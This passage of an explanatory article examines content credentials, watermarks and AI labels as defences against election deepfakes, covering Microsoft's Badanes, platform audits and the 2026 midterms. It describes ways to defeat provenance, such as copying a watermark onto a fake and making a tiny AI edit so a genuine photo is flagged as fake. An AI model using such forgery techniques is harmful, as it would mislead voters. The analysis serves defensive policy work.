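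Credentials have a better chance of helping against Russia's usual method of spreading a fake, as Badanes described it. Operatives post a video, often on Telegram, and get Russian state media to report on it. Friendly influencers share it, then ordinary users do, and eventually a mainstream outlet covers the online chatter. A newsroom could stop the process at that last step by asking where the video came from before running the story. This suggests that editors may have more use for credentials than voters do, though Badanes did not make this argument herself.

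### The limits she acknowledged

Badanes told KBKast that the industry had not yet got labels right, and asked whether using a filter on an Instagram photo meant it needed an AI label. In September 2024 she had raised a similar question about someone who used AI to make a sky bluer. She thought that a wholly generated picture should carry some indication, but that the companies had not settled what to do about edited ones. Voters would learn very little from a label that treated a bluer sky and a fabricated speech alike.

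She also made clear that the benefits depended on wide use. On KBKast, she began most of her claims about trust with some form of "if we can get to a place where", and she wanted the public to start asking for credentials.

On KBKast, she did not mention that platforms often strip metadata from files. She came closest in the *Future of Speech Online* discussion, where she said the effort was "kind of for naught" if Microsoft attached provenance to Bing images and Meta did not read it and show a label. There she was objecting to platforms that ignore credentials, not to platforms that delete them. Deletion leaves the next viewer with nothing to read, even on a site that supports the standard. She was encouraged that Meta and Google had joined C2PA, but admitted that 50 days before the election the work was "not all there".

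Badanes presented spotting warning signs as the first line of defence in her summer 2024 post for Microsoft, before the party conventions. By her KBKast interview, she was telling listeners that glassy skin, six fingers and garbled lettering were no longer reliable clues. Many people seem to agree. More than half of Americans in a September 2025 Pew survey were not confident that they could detect AI-generated content, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026).

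### Scepticism without cynicism

Badanes recommended "healthy skepticism" in place of visual clues. Before sharing something, people should ask whether they trust the source, whether they know where the item first came from, and how likely it is that someone has manipulated it, with or without AI. They should be especially careful with anything that fits what they already believe. A credential can help people determine where an item came from and sometimes whether someone manipulated it, but not whether to trust the source.

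She worried just as much about the opposite failure, that people would stop believing anything they saw online. She had already said in GZERO Media's *AI & election security* in 2024 that growing awareness of AI was good but was making people doubt what they were looking at. That doubt helps liars dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Tuquero's review includes two examples from the 2024 campaign. Trump falsely claimed that a photographed crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum.

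Provenance is much more useful for the crowd photo than for the rally video, because the disputed photo is genuine and its publisher has good reason to sign it. A news agency could use credentials to show that its camera had recorded the scene on that date and that nobody had altered the picture since. Credentials would have helped little in Robinson's case, which concerned old forum posts.

Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI in elections may itself reduce trust in democracy, and they list self-serving industry claims as one possible reason for the alarm. Badanes shared part of this concern, saying in September 2024 that Microsoft had to avoid exaggerating the threat so much that people trusted nothing.

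She cited Taiwan as an example of a public that had struck the right balance. Before its January 2024 election, a convincing deepfake showed a candidate who had dropped out endorsing another candidate. She said most people did not believe it because the government and civil society groups had long warned them to expect such things. She based this on what she had heard from the government, those groups and other people in Taiwan. The government and the groups had run the warnings, so they were hardly neutral judges. The endorsement was also implausible enough to make people suspicious even without the warnings.

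Ness, who had done research in Taiwan with Daepp, gave a less reassuring example on the *Ideas* podcast. He had seen an account on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that posted AI-made videos of Taiwanese politicians, each labeled as AI-generated. He asked one of the targets, the legislator Puma Shen, whether people believed them. Shen said his supporters did not, but opponents and people with little interest in politics might. Some would know a video was fake and still think it showed something he would do.

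The notice gave viewers accurate context about where the video came from, yet Shen expected it to damage him anyway, which is a problem for Badanes's argument as well as her example. Ness found that people in Taiwan responded along partisan lines when he raised AI and elections, but talked much more openly about fraud. Badanes had noticed something similar in her own work, and preferred to tell voters that she did not want anyone to defraud them.

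## Lost credentials, patchy adoption and the 2026 midterms

A credential can reassure voters only if it reaches them. In 2024 Badanes complained that other platforms might not read the credentials Microsoft attached to its images. Later tests found a more basic problem. Many apps and websites delete credentials, and a file can lose its credential before anyone uploads it.

### How a file loses its credential

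Videos can start losing their Content Credentials on a user's own computer. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, attached the credentials to its videos, and a reporter tested whether they survived saving for The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. Sora's download button kept the credential, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that saving an AI video to a laptop before posting it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on for labels. Cropping also defeated the labels. These steps take no skill, and people who don't intend to deceive anyone routinely take them.

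A file can also lose its manifest when someone uploads it, because platforms usually make their own smaller copies of what people post. The Washington Post tested this in 2025 by posting one Sora video on eight platforms. According to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real. It put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open, and did not mention AI.

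Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sit on C2PA's steering committee, so companies that help run the standard also own platforms that discarded its credentials. Badanes had used Microsoft's LinkedIn, one of the eight, as her example of a site that shows people where a picture came from, although she was talking about images and the Post used a video. One video is a very small sample, but failures on all eight platforms are unlikely to be chance.

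### Two audits of AI labels

Indicator ran two larger tests, posting AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube and counting how many the platforms labeled as AI. It published the first test in October 2025 and the second in March 2026, in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 516 posts | 169 labeled, about a third; Pinterest did best, at 55% |
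| March 2026 | more than 200 images and videos | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |

In the first audit, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only videos from its in-app tool. By March every platform except Instagram had improved, and Google was adding C2PA metadata more consistently. Labeling still depended on the generator, the upload device and the platform.

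Part of the trouble is that companies mark their files in different ways, which a shared standard was supposed to prevent. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that OpenAI and Google's Gemini record the type of source in C2PA metadata, while Meta AI uses an older field for photo metadata. Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they were not reading that field.

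Other gaps arise because platforms choose not to show users the credentials. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Hany Farid, the forensics researcher who contributed to the early white paper on provenance, said AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Farid has a stake in a rival approach because he co-founded a company that sells deepfake detection, but Brendan Quinn, who runs the IPTC, held a similar view. Quinn told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA immediately and lacked only the will.

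Indicator's audit is a limited test of Badanes's proposal. A platform could do well in it by reading the source type during the upload, adding an "AI" label and throwing away the rest of the manifest. A voter looking at a signed photo from the Rivera campaign would still have no way to see who signed it. Every platform failed the Post's test, which is closer to what a campaign needs.

### People who do not sign

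Makers of deceptive media can avoid the whole system by using a generator that adds no credential, or by removing the one it adds.

Honest people may also have good reasons not to sign. Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon examined these reasons in the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (September 2025), which draws on the technical documents and on interviews with people who had worked on the standard. They found that systems using C2PA to judge trustworthiness can rate a file as less trustworthy because it lacks C2PA metadata. C2PA warns against drawing that conclusion but can't stop a platform or a viewer from doing so.

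If a voter films someone intimidating people outside a polling place, a credential could include the time, the location and perhaps the voter's name. These details would help a reporter verify the clip but might also put the voter in danger. Without the credential, the clip may look suspicious. C2PA lets people remove some sensitive details and asks software makers to let users choose whether to sign. Kaye and Dixon warned that actual products could override those protections. They also quoted C2PA's assessment of possible harms, in which C2PA acknowledges that removed information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that governments might abuse the system.

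This is a serious objection to making credentials a general test of honesty. It is a much weaker objection to campaigns and election offices signing their content, because they want the public to know who they are.

A valid signature does not make a description true, and the World Privacy Forum noted that developers can also add their own types of assertion. C2PA opened its conformance programme in June 2025, the month the review's research ended, so Kaye and Dixon did not assess whether the programme keeps out careless or dishonest signers.

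### Recovering a lost manifest

Durable Content Credentials are meant to survive the stripping that the Post found. For the Rivera campaign's rally photo, recovery with a watermark would go roughly like this:

1. The campaign's software embeds an identifier in the picture as an imperceptible watermark and records the watermark in the manifest. It signs the manifest and stores a copy in an online database.
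2. A platform removes the manifest from the uploaded photo, but the watermark stays in the pixels.
3. A voter's checking software reads the watermark and asks the database for the matching manifest.
4. The software verifies the signature and shows the voter the campaign's record, perhaps with a thumbnail of the original.

The campaign can fingerprint an old photo years later and still find copies that are already online, but it can't add a watermark to copies that other people have.

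Besides a signing tool, either method needs a database that someone keeps running after the campaign has closed its office. The checking software must be able to read the specific watermark used and find the right database, and a platform or voter has to run the check. Recovery restores lost metadata, but it doesn't help when a platform reads the credentials and chooses not to show them.

Forgers can also attack the watermark. They might damage it until software can no longer read it, or copy it from a real photo onto a fake. If they copied it, the software would find a genuine Rivera manifest with a valid signature and show it beside the wrong picture. The file hash would not match, but that wouldn't prove forgery, because resizing a real photo also changes the hash. The voter would have to notice that the thumbnail looked different, which is easy if the forger has swapped the whole picture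 but hard if the forger has changed only one sign in the crowd.

### Microsoft's study of February 2026

Microsoft examined these weaknesses in a study of C2PA provenance, imperceptible watermarks and fingerprints. The researchers compared the three methods on images, audio and video, under several kinds of attack and in realistic workflows. They concluded that none of the methods could prevent digital deception on its own. Jessica Young, Microsoft's director of science and technology policy and a co-chair of the study, discussed the results in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*.

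They concluded that software could confirm a file's origin and history with high confidence if the publisher created and signed its C2PA manifest in a highly secure environment. They also accepted a manifest linked to a watermark, a method that suits far more media. Microsoft recommended this link partly because it could deter attacks and limit their effects.

Microsoft found that conventional offline devices, including ordinary cameras, could not provide high-confidence provenance. Young explained that people can alter these devices' records more easily. The researchers said manufacturers should build a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware, into them. This qualifies one of Badanes's simplest examples, the camera that signs a photo as it takes it, because a voter can rely on that signature only as far as the camera protects the signing key.

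The study's most worrying finding for elections concerns attacks that make real media look fake or fake media look real. Young gave the example of a genuine photo of a sports crowd in which 80 per cent of the people support the home team. Fans of the away team claim the crowd is fake. Someone then uses AI to make a tiny edit to one person in the corner, and current checking methods report that the picture is AI-generated. The methods have correctly detected the use of AI, but their result supports the false claim that the crowd is fake.

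The same trick would have worked well for anyone repeating Trump's false claim that AI had generated a crowd of Harris supporters. They could have used AI to change one face in the real photo, posted the edited copy and invited people to check it. A voter who saw "AI" in the result would probably have taken it as proof that the crowd was fake. The attack works because the label treats a small edit and a fabricated scene alike, the problem Badanes had raised with her example of a bluer sky.

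Microsoft suggested that checking tools should show which part of a picture someone had edited. A voter who saw a box around one face in the corner could tell that the rest of the crowd was unaffected. The researchers were wary of visible watermarks not backed by secure provenance, because forgers can copy a visible mark and people who trust it may not check any further.

Microsoft helped create C2PA, so its admissions of weakness are more persuasive than its confidence in the remedy. Outside researchers still need to test how well linked watermarks resist forgers and whether ordinary people understand the displays. Young acknowledged that Microsoft could not stop certain platforms from stripping provenance, and said of the technologies that "we don't want them to backfire" because people misunderstood them.

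### Pressure on companies before the midterms

The Tech Accord's commitments ran only to the end of 2024. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner wrote to social media companies, AI firms and makers of media software, asking for stronger action before the midterms. His letter recommended that platforms screen uploads for content credentials, which would address one of the main gaps that Indicator's audits found. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had advised campaigns to invest in provenance, told The American Prospect that platforms should renew their 2024 commitments.

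Lawmakers in Europe and California went beyond requests and imposed legal requirements. The EU has required labels on AI-generated or AI-modified content since 2 August 2026, according to the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that AI providers in the EU had until 2 December to make their content detectable in some way, and that California's law imposes duties on providers with at least one million users. Indicator reviewed thirteen companies' detection tools in August and judged that they needed work. The EU's December deadline also fell a month after the US midterms.

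OpenAI now combines two methods, much as Microsoft's researchers advised. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes the company's use of C2PA metadata with SynthID, an imperceptible watermark that Google developed. OpenAI also offers a preview of a public website that checks images for both. The site checks only for images from OpenAI's tools, so a negative result doesn't rule out another company's generator. OpenAI called provenance tools important but not "a complete solution". Google's plans include SynthID, support for C2PA and Backstory, a tool for looking into an image's origins, according to its trust and safety head in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026).

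### Microsoft's message to voters in 2026

On 15 September 2026 Badanes published *2026 midterm elections: Helping voters navigate election information in the age of AI* on Microsoft's policy blog. In her post before the 2024 conventions, she had promised to combat deepfakes. The new title shifts the emphasis to helping voters navigate information, as does the company's public campaign.

The 2024 version of "Check. Recheck. Vote" taught voters about the risks of deepfakes. Lisa Reppell, who leads Microsoft's work on information literacy for elections, told Microsoft (2026) that this year's version responds to a change in how people find election information. Many now ask a chatbot or read an AI summary above their search results. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center discussed the same change with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.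 He had already co-written a brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation.

Microsoft's *Check. Recheck. Vote* page begins with AI answers. It advises voters to open the sources a chatbot cites, see whether they support the answer, and confirm deadlines and polling places with an election office. Its later advice on deepfakes tells voters not to rely on appearance, but to ask where something first appeared, whether they can find the original, and whether reliable news organisations are reporting the same thing. Badanes recommended similar questions on KBKast.

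Microsoft's advice to voters covers provenance in one sentence, which tells them to look at AI labels or provenance information "when available" and to remember that not all AI-generated content will be labeled. The page mentions C2PA only near the bottom, in a note about Microsoft's 2024 commitments. This is much more modest than the "permanent record" that Smith and Hutson promised in 2023, and it is better advice given the platform test results. The wording is Microsoft's, and Badanes may well remain more hopeful than the page suggests.

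Signed media could still help voters follow the rest of the advice. Microsoft suggests checking what candidates have said against original speeches and candidates' websites. A campaign can make that easier by keeping signed recordings on its own site, where social media platforms can't strip the credentials.

### Asking a chatbot whether a video is real

Voters who use chatbots for election information will probably also ask them about suspicious videos, and the Brennan Center's 2026 tests suggest that the answers will often be wrong. In the test covered by The Decoder, ChatGPT failed to spot 92 per cent of fake videos made with Sora, another OpenAI product. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called one AI video authentic because it came from "Sora News", a news programme that does not exist.

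A chatbot that judges a video by its appearance is acting as a detector and is not very good at it. When a file still has its credential or watermark, the developer could have the chatbot read that first, as OpenAI's checking site does for images. That would help a chatbot recognize its own output, and failing to do so is the most embarrassing failure in these tests. If a file has no readable mark, the chatbot should say it does not know.

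### The fake video of James Talarico

Campaigns were using AI openly by 2026. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* counted at least 15 campaign ads with AI-generated content between November 2025 and March 2026. Most state laws on the subject require campaigns to disclose AI use but do not forbid it, according to The American Prospect.

One fake video in this election cycle showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. A credential from the software that made it could have identified the video as AI-generated, and a signature from its publisher could have identified who was responsible. Both would have worked only if the makers left the credential in place and platforms kept and displayed it. Makers who wanted to deceive viewers would have removed it. If they were willing to disclose their use of AI, the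 credential would mainly have helped people who saw a copy with the AI notice cropped out.

Talarico's campaign could have signed its own videos, but that would not have proved the fake was false, because recordings that show what a candidate said on some occasions can't rule out that he said something else on another. A video generated entirely by AI, unlike the altered Harris rally speech, also has no original to compare it with. Reporters would still have had to ask when and where he was supposed to have spoken, and look for other evidence of the event.

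Even a perfect label might not have undone the damage, because viewers can know that a video is fake and still think it shows what a politician is like, as Puma Shen had feared in Taiwan. Media outlets projected that Talarico had won on 3 November, according to a photo caption on GZERO Media's *A Message From Microsoft*. The video therefore did not lose him the seat, though it may have lost him votes.
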